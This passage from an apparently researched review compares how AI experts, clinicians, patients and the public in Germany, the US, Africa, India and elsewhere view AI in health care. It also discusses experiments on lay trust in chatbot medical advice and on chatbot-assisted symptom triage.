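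Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI might do or be within ten years. The scenarios ranged from "carries out medical diagnoses" to "destroys humanity". People rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether they would consider it positive or negative if it came true (a rating the researchers call "value"). They answered on six-point scales, which have no neutral middle, and the researchers converted the answers to a range from −100 to +100. The approach follows the psychometric model, which explains attitudes to a technology through the risks and benefits people perceive in it.

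Across all scenarios, the experts saw less risk than the public (19.3 against 34.7) and more benefit (15.3 against −5.2). The experts' average value rating was −4.0, and the public's was −19.7. Both averages are negative partly because the list contains many frightening scenarios, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either average alone. Brauner and colleagues describe the differences between the groups as generally small compared with the variation within each group.

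Four of the scenarios bear directly on health and care:

| Within ten years, AI ... | Risk (experts / public) | Benefit (experts / public) | Value (experts / public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| carries out medical diagnoses | 4.9 / 20.9 | 54.3 / 32.3 | 60.5 / 16.0 |
| decides on medical treatments | 12.8 / 45.9 | 55.1 / 5.8 | 38.5 / −15.1 |
| improves our health | −18.7 / 5.2 | 61.3 / 31.1 | 56.0 / 23.8 |
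| serves as a conversation partner in elderly care | −23.1 / −5.9 | 42.7 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 18.1 |

Brauner and colleagues list medical diagnosis among the areas where experts and the public converge. This holds only for its rank, which was second-highest for value among the experts and fifth-highest among the public, out of 71 scenarios. Both groups view AI diagnosis favorably, but the experts rated its value 44.5 points higher, a gap nearly three times the average.

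Experts and the public disagree outright about using AI to decide on treatment. The public rates this use 31 points lower than diagnosis, a drop from mildly positive to mildly negative. Experts rate it 22 points lower than diagnosis, but their rating remains clearly positive.

Each person saw only 15 scenarios, so about 25 experts and 230 members of the public rated each one. A typical rating differed from the group's average by about 60 points, so the difference between the groups on a single scenario has a margin of error of roughly 25 points. The gaps in value for diagnosis and treatment are much larger than that, but the 11-point gap for elderly care and the 16-point gap in the risk of AI diagnosis could be due to chance.

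Experts were more worried than the public about some scenarios. They thought AI was much more likely to prefer certain groups of people (66.7 against 13.0) and rated this outcome as worse (−59.4 against −32.5). They also had a more negative view of criminals misusing AI and of AI dividing society. Unequal treatment of different groups was also a central worry for the experts in *Nteasee*. German AI academics and experts on African health may therefore share a concern, even though one group appears more optimistic than its public and the other more cautious. Experts would seem more cautious than the public in a survey only about bias, but less cautious in one only about diagnosis.

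The samples differ in ways other than expertise. The experts' median age was 36.5 and the public's was 51, and 93 of the 119 experts were men. The public answered in German and the experts in English. If German women in AI are less optimistic than their male colleagues, as American women in AI are, a panel with more women would have given answers somewhat closer to the public's.

### Different perceptions or different priorities

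Experts might rate AI more highly because they see less risk and more benefit in it. They might also see the same risks and simply mind them less. Brauner and colleagues tested this with a regression, a method that finds the equation that best predicts one rating from others. Their equation predicts each person's overall value rating from that person's average ratings of risk and benefit:

value = baseline − (risk weight × risk) + (benefit weight × benefit)

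The experts' risk weight was 0.195 and the public's was 0.361, so a given increase in perceived risk lowered the experts' opinion of AI about half as much as the public's. The benefit weights were closer, at 0.623 for the experts and 0.703 for the public. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more heavily than the public does.

That is a fair description of the weights, but the weights do not explain why the experts' average rating is higher. The published figures are enough to check this, although the calculation is not one that Brauner and colleagues report. With the ratings written as fractions, the two equations give:

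- **Experts:** −0.101 − (0.195 × 0.193) + (0.623 × 0.153) ≈ −0.043, or −4.3 points.
- **Public:** −0.036 − (0.361 × 0.347) + (0.703 × −0.052) ≈ −0.198, or −19.8 points.

These match the published averages of −4.0 and −19.7, as they should, because a regression of this kind always passes through the averages. The match confirms that the weights and the ratings are on the same scale.

Now suppose that the public kept its own perceptions of risk and benefit but judged them as the experts do. Putting the public's ratings into the experts' equation gives:

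−0.101 − (0.195 × 0.347) + (0.623 × −0.052) ≈ −0.201, or −20.1 points.

If the public kept its perceptions but judged them as the experts do, its opinion of AI would hardly change. The experts' lighter risk weight would raise it by almost 6 points, but their lower baseline (−0.101 against −0.036) would reduce it by 6.5. If the experts kept their perceptions but judged them as the public does, their average would rise slightly, from −4.3 to about +0.2. The experts' way of weighing risks and benefits therefore does not make them more favourable overall, and may make them a little less so.

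Differences in perception therefore account for the whole gap, and most of it comes from perceived benefit. The difference in perceived benefit accounts for 12.8 points with the experts' weights and 14.4 with the public's, while the difference in perceived risk accounts for 3.0 and 5.6. The German public's lower opinion of AI comes more from doubt that it will be useful than from fear of what it will do.

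The calculation covers all 71 scenarios, and the balance could be different for health alone. With only 119 experts, the estimate of −20.1 could be several points off. The regression also cannot establish that perceptions of risk and benefit cause the overall opinion, because someone who dislikes AI in general may rate it unfavorably on every scale.

### Clinicians and patients

AI researchers know the technology, but few will use it on a patient. Philips, which sells scanners, monitors and AI software to hospitals, surveys clinicians and patients for its Future Health Index. In the 2025 edition, which ran from December 2024 to March 2025, 63% of healthcare professionals and 48% of patients were optimistic that AI could improve patient care, according to EMARKETER's *Physicians are more bullish on AI in healthcare than patients*.

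Both percentages appear to be for the United States, but the size of the American sample is less clear. EMARKETER, a market research firm, reports 2,000 clinicians and 1,007 consumers in the US, but the index covers many countries, and the round figure for clinicians may be an international total. Even with only 200 American clinicians, the margin of error on the 15-point difference would be about 7 points, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap.

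Philips benefits when hospitals believe their staff want AI, so there is reason for caution about its choice of questions. "Could improve" is an easy standard to meet. The question also leaves people to imagine their own tool, and clinicians and patients may well imagine different ones. The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports that over 80% already used AI at work, mostly to write notes and summarise documents. More than three-quarters said AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023. A doctor who thinks of a program that writes up consultations may be optimistic for reasons that would not reassure a patient thinking of a program that looks for tumours.

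The same physicians were much less keen on patients using AI themselves. Most accepted that patients would ask a chatbot general questions about health and medicines, but nearly half said they would never want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results. Their greatest concerns about AI were privacy and the patient-physician relationship.

Patients seem to have the opposite preference. Medical Economics reports that in a national survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, American adults tended to trust AI-generated answers to their own health questions but preferred that their physician not use AI tools. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that a quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and that nearly all who use them for health find the information helpful.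 People who found chatbots useless have probably stopped using them, so satisfaction among users is bound to look high. Still, these surveys suggest that doctors and patients are each more comfortable with AI when they control the tool. If so, doctors will look more trusting than patients in a survey about AI in the clinic, and less trusting in a survey about chatbots at home.

Zocdoc, which runs an online booking service for medical appointments, hired a polling firm to question 1,186 patients and 1,000 American healthcare providers in February 2026, according to HealthExec. Among the providers, 83% had needed to correct misinformation from AI during a visit, but 77% said that patients who used AI asked more thoughtful questions. The 83% figure doesn't measure how often AI is wrong, because a provider who made one correction in a year would count, and providers seldom hear about cases where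 a chatbot was right and the patient stayed at home.

### When a clinician can overrule the AI

Clinicians seem more doubtful than the public in a survey Gallup published in November 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*, reports that over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment if a clinician could review and override them. Yesil (2026), in *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*, reports that only 36% of primary care clinicians believed their patients were comfortable with such decisions, a gap of 20 points. This implies that about 56% of the public were comfortable.

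The 36% measures what clinicians believe about their patients, and a doctor can trust a tool while expecting patients to refuse it. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, presents the poll as a difference in the two groups' own comfort, but showing that would require asking clinicians how comfortable they themselves were. Judging by the 36%, clinicians seem to underestimate their patients' openness to AI, as the experts in the African interviews may have done. Some of the 20-point gap could also come from the wording, if the clinicians pictured an AI that nobody could overrule.

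Pew got a very different answer from the public a few months earlier. For *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI in their own healthcare for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. A local news report, *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), describes the question as being about a provider who "relied on" AI. That phrase suggests a doctor who defers to the AI, whereas Gallup's wording, which drew roughly 26 points more support, describes a doctor who supervises it.

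The right to override is unlikely to explain all of that difference, because the polls used different samples and probably different answer options. Pew's own results suggest that the options matter. Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI*, a 2022 survey of 11,004 adults, also found 60% uncomfortable, but IT-Online reports that 39% were comfortable. The 2022 answers add up to 99% and the 2026 answers to only 90%. A new "not sure" option would account for this, so the apparent fall in comfort from 39% to 30% may not reflect a change in opinion.

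The 2026 survey provides better evidence that oversight matters, because the same people considered AI with and without a human check. For translating between patients and staff, 52% were open to AI if a human did a final review, and 26% were open to AI working alone. Another 12% wanted no AI at all. About half or more were open to AI analysing scans and lab tests with human review. Few wanted AI to diagnose on its own, and 5% would let it decide insurance claims without review. A stricter test would randomly assign people to read about the same diagnostic tool with or without a clinician's right to override it.

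Headline figures vary widely in other American polls from 2026. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that one in four Americans are comfortable with their doctor using AI. HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026) reports a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre in which 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. With Pew's 30% and Gallup's 56% also available, a writer could describe Americans as either hostile or welcoming by choosing one poll. Accounts of the trend also differ. Ohio State found openness falling, Pew found discomfort unchanged since 2022, and Vaidya describes patients as growing more comfortable.

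A clinician's right to override AI also leaves the patient's influence unclear. In the June 2026 survey, Pew Research Center found that 53% of Americans thought they had little or no say in whether a provider used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say. Some of the discomfort in these polls may come from being left out of the decision, and a doctor's supervision would not remove it.

Members of the public differ in their views as much as experts do. Yam and colleagues found that 55% of Americans with high incomes expected AI to improve patients' health, compared with 25% of those with low incomes. People with more education were also more favourable. The African survey's respondents were unusually well educated, which may have made them more optimistic than the wider population. Their youth is a less likely explanation. Among Americans under 30, 45% thought AI would worsen patients' health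 and 31% thought it would improve it, while more adults over 65 expected improvement than harm. If young Africans resembled young Americans, the survey's young sample would have been unusually pessimistic.

### The direction of the gap by expert and question

The table shows the main comparisons. Gallup's row compares patients' comfort with AI to clinicians' guesses about that comfort, so it does not show which group trusts AI more.

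| Survey | Experts | Question | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, US | AI conference authors and speakers | Will AI have a positive effect on medical care over 20 years? | Experts more favourable (84% to 44%) |
| McClain and colleagues, US | AI conference authors and speakers | Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI? | Little difference (experts 70%, public 66%) |
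| McClain and colleagues, US | AI experts at universities | Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly? | Little difference (experts 60%, public 59%) |
| Brauner and colleagues, Germany | AI academics | Value of AI that carries out diagnoses | Experts more favourable (+60.5 to +16.0) |
| Brauner and colleagues, Germany | AI academics | Value of AI that prefers certain groups of people | Experts more negative (−59.4 to −32.5) |
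| Philips index 2025, reported by EMARKETER, apparently US | Healthcare professionals | Optimistic that AI could improve patient care? | Experts more favourable (63% to 48%) |
| Gallup 2026, reported by Vaidya and Yesil, US | Primary care clinicians | Are patients comfortable with AI making clinical decisions? | Patients more comfortable than clinicians believed (about 56% to 36%) |

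## What patients and health workers in poorer countries say

In poorer countries, researchers have mostly questioned patients and health professionals in separate studies, with different questionnaires. These studies can show whether patients are hopeful about health AI and whether clinicians are wary of it, but not how far apart the two groups are. Patients are fairly hopeful, though apparently less so than the respondents in *Nteasee*. Clinicians sound enthusiastic when asked about benefits and worried when asked about risks.

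There is little research on what patients and health workers in poorer countries think about AI in health. Of the 41 studies of public opinion that Nascimento and colleagues reviewed, 15 took place in the United States, eight in China, two in Türkiye, one in India and none in Africa or Latin America. Middle-income countries account for 11 of the studies (27%), but only three excluding China. No study came from a low-income country. The review covered papers only up to 2024, and researchers have since begun to fill the gap. For example, in *Patient attitudes toward artificial intelligence in Jordanian Healthcare*, Al-Dabbas, Khandakji and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 hospital patients in three Jordanian governorates about usefulness, trust, privacy and human contact.

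### Surveys of patients and the public

The largest survey that includes poorer countries, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covers AI in general. Researchers questioned over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. A Melbourne Business School article with the same title reports that three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with two in five in advanced economies. People in emerging economies were also more likely to report benefits from AI (82% vs. 65%) and training in it (50% vs. 32%). Nicole Gillespie, who led the study, thinks this is likely because AI offers people in these countries greater relative benefits and opportunities. The 20-point gap in trust may not apply to health,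 since someone may trust a translation app but hesitate to trust an AI diagnosis.

The gap between richer and poorer countries nearly disappears among hospital patients. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. Staff handed out the questionnaires and displayed them in waiting rooms, most often in radiology departments. Any adult patient who could fill in the form unaided could take part. In the Global South, which covers most of Africa, Asia and Latin America, 59% of patients had a positive view of AI in health care, compared with 57% in the Global North. This survey and the one on general trust in AI differ in subject, respondents and date, so they do not contradict each other. They suggest that general trust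 in AI does not reliably predict opinions of medical AI.

The 728 African patients were slightly less positive than the Europeans and about twice as likely to be negative. Four of the questions asked how much patients trusted AI with tasks such as diagnosis, and the table gives the range of answers across those four.

| | African patients | European patients |
|---|---|---|
| Positive view of AI in health care | 51% | 55% |
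| Negative view of AI in health care | 18% | 10% |
| Trust AI much or very much | 41–49% | 36–47% |
| Trust AI little or very little | 25–27% | 14–19% |
| Want no use of AI, whatever the disease | 18% | 10% |
| Want doctors to diagnose with AI but make the final decision | 69% | 77% |

African patients were more divided than Europeans, with more at both ends of the trust scale and fewer in the middle. Lack of schooling is unlikely to explain their doubts, because 55% of them had a university degree, compared with 36% of the Europeans, and in American polls people with more education are more favourable to health AI. However, more of them described their health as poor or very poor (17%, compared with 9%), and people who are seriously ill may have less patience with a new technology, or worse experiences of the hospital that would use it.

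The comparison also depends on a small number of hospitals. Patients at the same hospital tend to give similar answers, perhaps because they share a town and a set of doctors. Busch and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.22, which means that differences between sites account for about 22% of the variation in answers. This reduces how much each extra patient adds. A standard formula converts a clustered sample into the number of independently chosen people who would provide the same information. Busch and colleagues do not report this calculation, but with their average of 187 patients per hospital, it gives:

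728 / (1 + 186 × 0.22) ≈ 17 people

The true figure for Africa depends on how many hospitals took part there, but is probably in the dozens rather than the hundreds. The difference between 51% and 55% therefore means very little, and one or two unusual hospitals could have produced even the larger difference in negative views.

The preference for a doctor to make the final decision is better supported, because large majorities on every continent shared it. Only 3.5% of the African patients wanted AI to diagnose alone. Providing a doctor to make that decision is harder in a low-resource setting than in a German hospital, since a shortage of doctors is often the reason for introducing the tool. Patients who approve of AI on the understanding that a doctor will check it have not approved its use where no doctor is available.

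Kuşcu Şahin (2026), in *Development and Examination of the Psychometric Properties*, developed a questionnaire on health AI and tested it on 404 adults in Türkiye, a middle-income country, in August and September 2025. Respondents received the link through personal networks, WhatsApp and social media, mainly in the Mediterranean province of Hatay. On scales from 1 to 5, they averaged 4.20 for acceptance of health AI and 3.95 for its usefulness, but only 2.50 for trust.

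People who considered AI more useful also tended to accept it more (a correlation of 0.80), but they trusted it only slightly more (0.20). Perceived usefulness statistically accounts for about 65% of the variation in acceptance and only 4% of the variation in trust. If Kuşcu Şahin had asked only about usefulness and acceptance, the respondents in Hatay would have looked like another optimistic public.

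The low trust score is harder to interpret. Kuşcu Şahin reads it mainly as caution about privacy, data security and confidentiality. Someone who worries about who will see their records may still believe that an AI diagnosis is correct, so the score is weak evidence of doubts about accuracy. The sample was also unusually comfortable with technology. About 60% of respondents were university graduates, and Kuşcu Şahin excluded people over 60 on the advice of experts, who thought older people might struggle with technology. Kuşcu Şahin suggests this could have raised the usefulness scores and lowered the trust score, because technology enthusiasts tend to be more sensitive to privacy, data security and how algorithms work.

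### Surveys of African clinicians

Health professionals in a Nigerian survey seem optimistic about AI. For *Perception of artificial intelligence and machine learning applications*, Adigwe and Onavbavba (2026) surveyed 404 of them between March and August 2023. They randomly selected one state from each of Nigeria's six zones and then public and private health facilities within it, which is a better method than posting a link online. Most respondents were pharmacists, physicians or nurses. About two-thirds agreed that AI could help physicians make accurate decisions and help radiologists make accurate diagnoses, and 74% agreed that it could improve access to health care.

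But the questionnaire covered the uses and benefits of AI and left out its risks. Respondents rated their agreement with 23 statements about what AI could do. A nurse who expected faster diagnosis and also feared dangerous mistakes could report only the first opinion. The Philips index has a similar weakness, since Philips asked clinicians whether AI "could improve" care. People also tend to agree with statements in surveys, which raises the score when every statement is favourable. Adigwe and Onavbavba conclude that the workforce is ready for large-scale use of AI, but their results show only that most professionals expect it to be useful. The respondents were also young, with 68% aged 30 or under and 71% in practice for less than five years.

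Senior doctors in the same region raised many more doubts when the questionnaire allowed them to. In *Artificial intelligence awareness, usage, and readiness*, Mamven, Oleribe and colleagues (2026) surveyed 143 fellows of the West African College of Physicians, which trains specialists in 14 countries. They recruited the fellows at a workshop in Abuja, Nigeria, and collected answers between October 2024 and January 2025. About 86% of the fellows practised in Nigeria. Nearly all (98%) believed AI could improve medical education, but 68% were concerned about its potential risks or ethics, 55% about its accuracy and 39% about bias. Only 20% mentioned job losses, which members of the African public had raised more than almost any other concern.

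At least half of these doctors must have both expected AI to improve medical education and doubted its accuracy. Their doubts may partly reflect inexperience, since only 23% had attended any training on AI and 36% felt comfortable using it. The survey was mostly about teaching medicine, so it is only indirect evidence of how far they would rely on AI when caring for patients.

The Nigerian professionals and the West African fellows differ in age and seniority, but researchers also asked them different questions, and that difference alone is large enough to explain the contrast in their answers. Together, the surveys show clinicians who expect a good deal from AI and express serious reservations when asked, so neither survey supports describing African experts as simply cautious.

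### Community health workers in rural India

Interviews can show what people intend to do with a tool they say they trust. *It cannot do all of my work* (Okolo, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) reports telephone interviews with 21 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, a north Indian state with some of the country's poorest health. To the researchers' knowledge, it was the first study of how such workers perceive AI. A local organisation that trains health workers contacted them and passed on the details of those who were interested. All were women, with an average of 12 years' experience. The interviews took place between June and August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

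The researchers first sent each woman a short WhatsApp video, then talked to her in Hindi for about 40 minutes. In the video, a health worker scans a sick baby with an AI app on her phone, and the app diagnoses pneumonia. The narrator mentions that the app sometimes makes mistakes. Interviewees often praise a technology to please the researchers who show it to them, so Okolo and colleagues made two versions of the video. Eight women saw a mother who welcomed the app, and 13 saw a mother who distrusted it. The two groups gave similar answers, although with so few people the study could have detected only a very large difference.

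All 21 health workers said they knew nothing about AI, and 17 said they would trust the app. One reasoned, "The app is a machine, hence it is trustworthy." Several assumed that an app that could recognise pneumonia could also recognise other conditions, such as fever, hunger or cancer. In a survey, the 17 would have appeared as 81% trust. But when the researchers asked which they would trust if the app contradicted their own diagnosis, only six of the women chose the app, and 19 believed that patients would trust the health worker over the app.

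Their plans for dealing with mistakes are more worrying than their level of trust. Fifteen women expected to recognise a wrong diagnosis from their own knowledge and would repeat the scan until the app's diagnosis matched theirs. Only one considered that she might fail to notice an error. Repeating a test until it gives the expected answer makes it much less useful as a second opinion. Suppose the app is right 90% of the time, its errors are independent, and a health worker wrongly believes that a baby is healthy. A single scan would support her mistake 10% of the time. If she scans up to three times and stops when the result matches her belief, that probability rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

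Three female health workers said they would not tell patients if the app malfunctioned or contradicted them. They had spent years persuading families to take their advice and feared that a visible disagreement would undo that work. One planned to tell the family that she felt unwell and would come back later. Their patients could come to trust the app highly because they never hear about its failures.

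These women had medical training and were responsible for patients every day, but their views on AI were closer to those of the African public than to those of the doctors the same researchers interviewed. Working in health care had not by itself made them cautious about AI.

### People who develop health AI in poorer countries

Developers were more guarded. Baka and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, held online interviews with 11 AI researchers and 10 people who worked for or owned small startups. The participants lived in 13 countries across Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Baka and colleagues recruited them from grantees of the International Development Research Centre, a Canadian funder, and preferred people with at least three years' experience of AI in health. The participants are AI experts, so their answers are not evidence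 of what patients think.

The developers presumably expect health AI to do some good, since they chose to work on it, but they insisted that a health professional must check every AI-assisted diagnosis. They also warned that models trained on data from rich countries could be biased or irrelevant in their own countries. One described a model that was 99% accurate but of little practical use. A model could score that high on clear hospital scans but fail on images from an old machine, or correctly detect a disease that no clinic in the district can treat. Participants also said that many local developers and regulators have no training in AI ethics, so they depend on foreign experts to oversee the tools.

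AI experts in the United States and Germany seemed more optimistic than the public, but the AI experts Baka and colleagues interviewed seemed cautious. The methods probably explain part of the difference. The American and German experts rated benefits and risks on scales, while Baka and colleagues asked open questions about ethics and human oversight. They also drew on participatory design principles when writing their questions, so it is not surprising that participants recommended designing tools with local communities. The participants' complaints about imported data are stronger evidence, because they come from people who have tried to get models to work with such data.

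### The conditions that lay people attach

Lay people in rich countries also add conditions to their optimism when researchers give them time to talk. In *Promise or Peril?*, Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington (2026) studied 18 Black adults in a city in the south-eastern United States in June and July 2024. The researchers work at Google and recruited from the company's pool of volunteers. Participants had to be interested in racial equity in health and have either some familiarity with AI or experience in health care. They filled in a survey, and 16 then attended workshops of about three hours in groups of up to six.

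In the survey, 11 of the 18 respondents (61%) expected AI to lead to better health outcomes for patients, compared with 38% of Americans in a 2022 national survey. Parker and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a statistical comparison. Even in a random sample of 18 people, a result of 61% would be compatible with a true figure from about 40% to 80%. Fifteen respondents wanted AI used in their own skin cancer screening, but only seven would want to use a chatbot for mental health support.

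Many of these hopeful people also had strong objections, as the workshops showed. One man thought a chatbot could reduce racial disparities in mental health by starting a conversation that people were not having with anyone else. A couple of minutes later he worried that it might become a "crutch" and tell users they were fine. Another thought AI might diagnose skin cancer better than a doctor, but would not want it used if he had surgery. Some participants hoped AI would provide a second opinion when a doctor treated them unfairly. They also feared that doctors would use it unfairly, that it would misdiagnose people, and that it would have the same faults as the humans who made it.

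Their fears had a factual basis. Parker and colleagues describe a widely discussed algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. It missed more than half of the Black patients who should have qualified, because it used past spending as a measure of need, and patients with poor access to care had lower spending. People can know this and still hope for a fairer second opinion from AI without being naive. When the researchers showed participants the group's own survey results, two worried about how much faith the others had in AI.

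*Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mixture in Britain. Between September and December 2024, the researchers questioned 20 people by interview or, if participants preferred, by long questionnaire. They deliberately sought people who might be at greater risk from medical AI, so 17 of the 20 belonged to at least one minority or marginalised group, and the sample does not represent the British public as a whole. Participants included disabled people, carers and people with little technical ability. To give them a concrete example, the researchers described DAISY, a prototype robotic system they had helped develop for assessing patients in a hospital emergency department.

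Participants were cautiously optimistic about medical AI, but all 20 were concerned about harms that could occur even if the technology worked as intended. They worried about losing control over their care, about discrimination, and about tools that some people could not use because of a disability, their language or the cost. They thought regulators should be mainly responsible for preventing these harms. The concern was unanimous partly because the researchers had explained this kind of harm to the participants and asked about it. But the participants added details about who might be harmed and how, which the researchers could not have supplied from a list of standard risks.

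### What a conversation adds to a rating

A rating scale allows only one answer, and people usually give one even if their opinion depends on circumstances. An interviewer can change the circumstances and ask again, as Okolo and colleagues did when they asked first about trust in the app and then about trust in an app that disagreed with the health worker. An interviewer can also ask about habits that people wouldn't think to report on a form. Few of the Indian health workers saw a privacy problem with the app, so a survey would have recorded low concern. Further questions revealed that 12 of the 17 who used smartphones shared them with their families, and that one woman's husband read her messages and told her when something had arrived for work. A developer would need to know this before storing videos of sick babies on the phone.

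Counts from interviews are harder to interpret than survey percentages because participants may not all answer the same questions. Okolo and colleagues revised their questions after each interview, as qualitative researchers often do, so the three women who said they would hide the app's failures are a minimum. Others might have said the same if the subject had come up. Small groups recruited through an organisation or a company's mailing list also cannot show how common an opinion is in a country.

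Both methods have missed many of the people health AI is supposed to help. Busch and colleagues offered their questionnaire in 26 languages, but none was indigenous to Africa, so African patients had to read and answer in a language such as English, French or Portuguese. They also had to be at a hospital, which excluded people who live too far away or cannot pay. Kuşcu Şahin reached only people who were online, and Parker and colleagues required participants to read and write English. The Indian study interviewed workers in Hindi, but they needed their own or a shared phone to receive a video, and most had finished high school.

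An adult who cannot read, has no phone and speaks a minority language could not have taken part in any of these studies, except perhaps the British one. Such people may be more hopeful about AI than the respondents because they have less health care to lose, or more suspicious because outsiders have let them down before. The Indian health workers predicted that families would trust them more than the app, but Okolo and colleagues did not interview any families. The app would depend on the trust of mothers with sick babies, but the study included such a mother only as a character in the video.

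## Experiments on how well people judge and use AI health advice

Experiments can test whether people's opinions of health AI are right, provided the researchers know which advice is correct. Surveys and interviews only record those opinions. The experiments so far suggest that lay people have trouble telling good AI advice from bad, and that they get much less help from a capable chatbot than it could give. They also suggest that AI diagnoses better than many doctors expect, and that doctors follow its wrong advice too readily.

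### Lay ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether lay people's trust in an answer depends on its accuracy. They had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health platform. Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). By their combined scores, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low.

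The researchers picked 30 answers by doctors, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate AI answers. They ran three experiments with about 100 people each, recruited online and mostly aged 18 to 49, and showed each person ten randomly chosen answers. In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, close to chance, and were nearly as confident when wrong as when right.

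In another experiment, 96 people rated the answers without being told who had written them.

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants trusted the accurate AI answers only 0.20 points more than the inaccurate ones, about a fifth of the typical spread in ratings and too small a difference to protect them. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause was a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed", which sounds careful but would mislead someone who did not know the answer.

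The "inaccurate" answers may have been better than their label suggests. An answer that three physicians rated "maybe" and the fourth rated "yes" counted as inaccurate, even though nobody had called it wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Three of them scored the AI's answers significantly lower than the doctors' answers, while six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Because the groups were small and made up of different people, this is only suggestive evidence of prejudice against AI. But if knowing the source lowered the original physicians' ratings, some of the lay trust in the "inaccurate" answers was justified.

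The third experiment does not support the implication in the paper's title that people trust AI too much because it is AI. Shekar and colleagues told participants at random that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly made little difference, but participants trusted the AI's accurate answers more when told a doctor had written them. Clear writing is a likelier explanation for the AI's high ratings. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand, and some were abrupt and full of typos. Respondents to the African survey who called a chatbot's reply fully accurate may also have been judging how well it was written.

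### Lay people working with a chatbot

Patients who use a chatbot also have to describe their problem and decide what to do about the reply. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on when to seek care, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a clinician.

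Bean and colleagues (2026), a team led from the University of Oxford, tested how well chatbots help people decide what to do about medical symptoms. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain written scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use, such as a search engine.

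The models identified the correct condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026).

Transcripts of the conversations show that many users initially left out details of the scenario, as about half did in a sample that the researchers read closely. A relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds of the conversations, compared with 95% when the models had the full scenario. A doctor would have asked for the missing facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Language models are less likely to detect missing information.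 *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes this to their training, which teaches them to continue the text they are given, not to identify what is absent from it.

Users then had to recognise the right suggestion. The chatbots usually suggested more than one condition, and most suggestions were wrong, so users had to do some of the diagnosis themselves. Out of 100 users, about 67 would have seen a relevant condition on the screen, but at most about 34 would have included one in their answer, so roughly half of those who received a useful suggestion did not use it. In a survey, these people would be classed as trusting too little, whereas the participants who believed inaccurate answers in the GPT-3 experiment trusted too much. Both groups lacked a way to tell which suggestions were good.

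The models were much weaker at recommending what to do. On their own, they chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, so most of the failure on this task came from the models. Even a sound reply can leave people unsure of the next step. In an example from *CARE-Bench*, someone tells a chatbot only that they feel dizzy. The reply mixes self-care advice, emergency warnings and questions, but puts the questions last when they should have come first.

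These results cast doubt on whether satisfaction measures help. The satisfied chatbot users in the Pew Research Center survey may have felt helped without making better decisions than they would have made with a search engine.

The three models date from the spring of 2024, so they were more than two years old by December 2026, and GPT-3 was about six. Newer models know more medicine, but that alone could not have helped Bean and colleagues' participants name conditions much better, since the models already got 95% right when they had all the facts. A newer chatbot would have to do better in conversation, by asking for missing facts and committing to a clear recommendation. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* proposes testing for these behaviors, including whether a chatbot asks key questions before answering and corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

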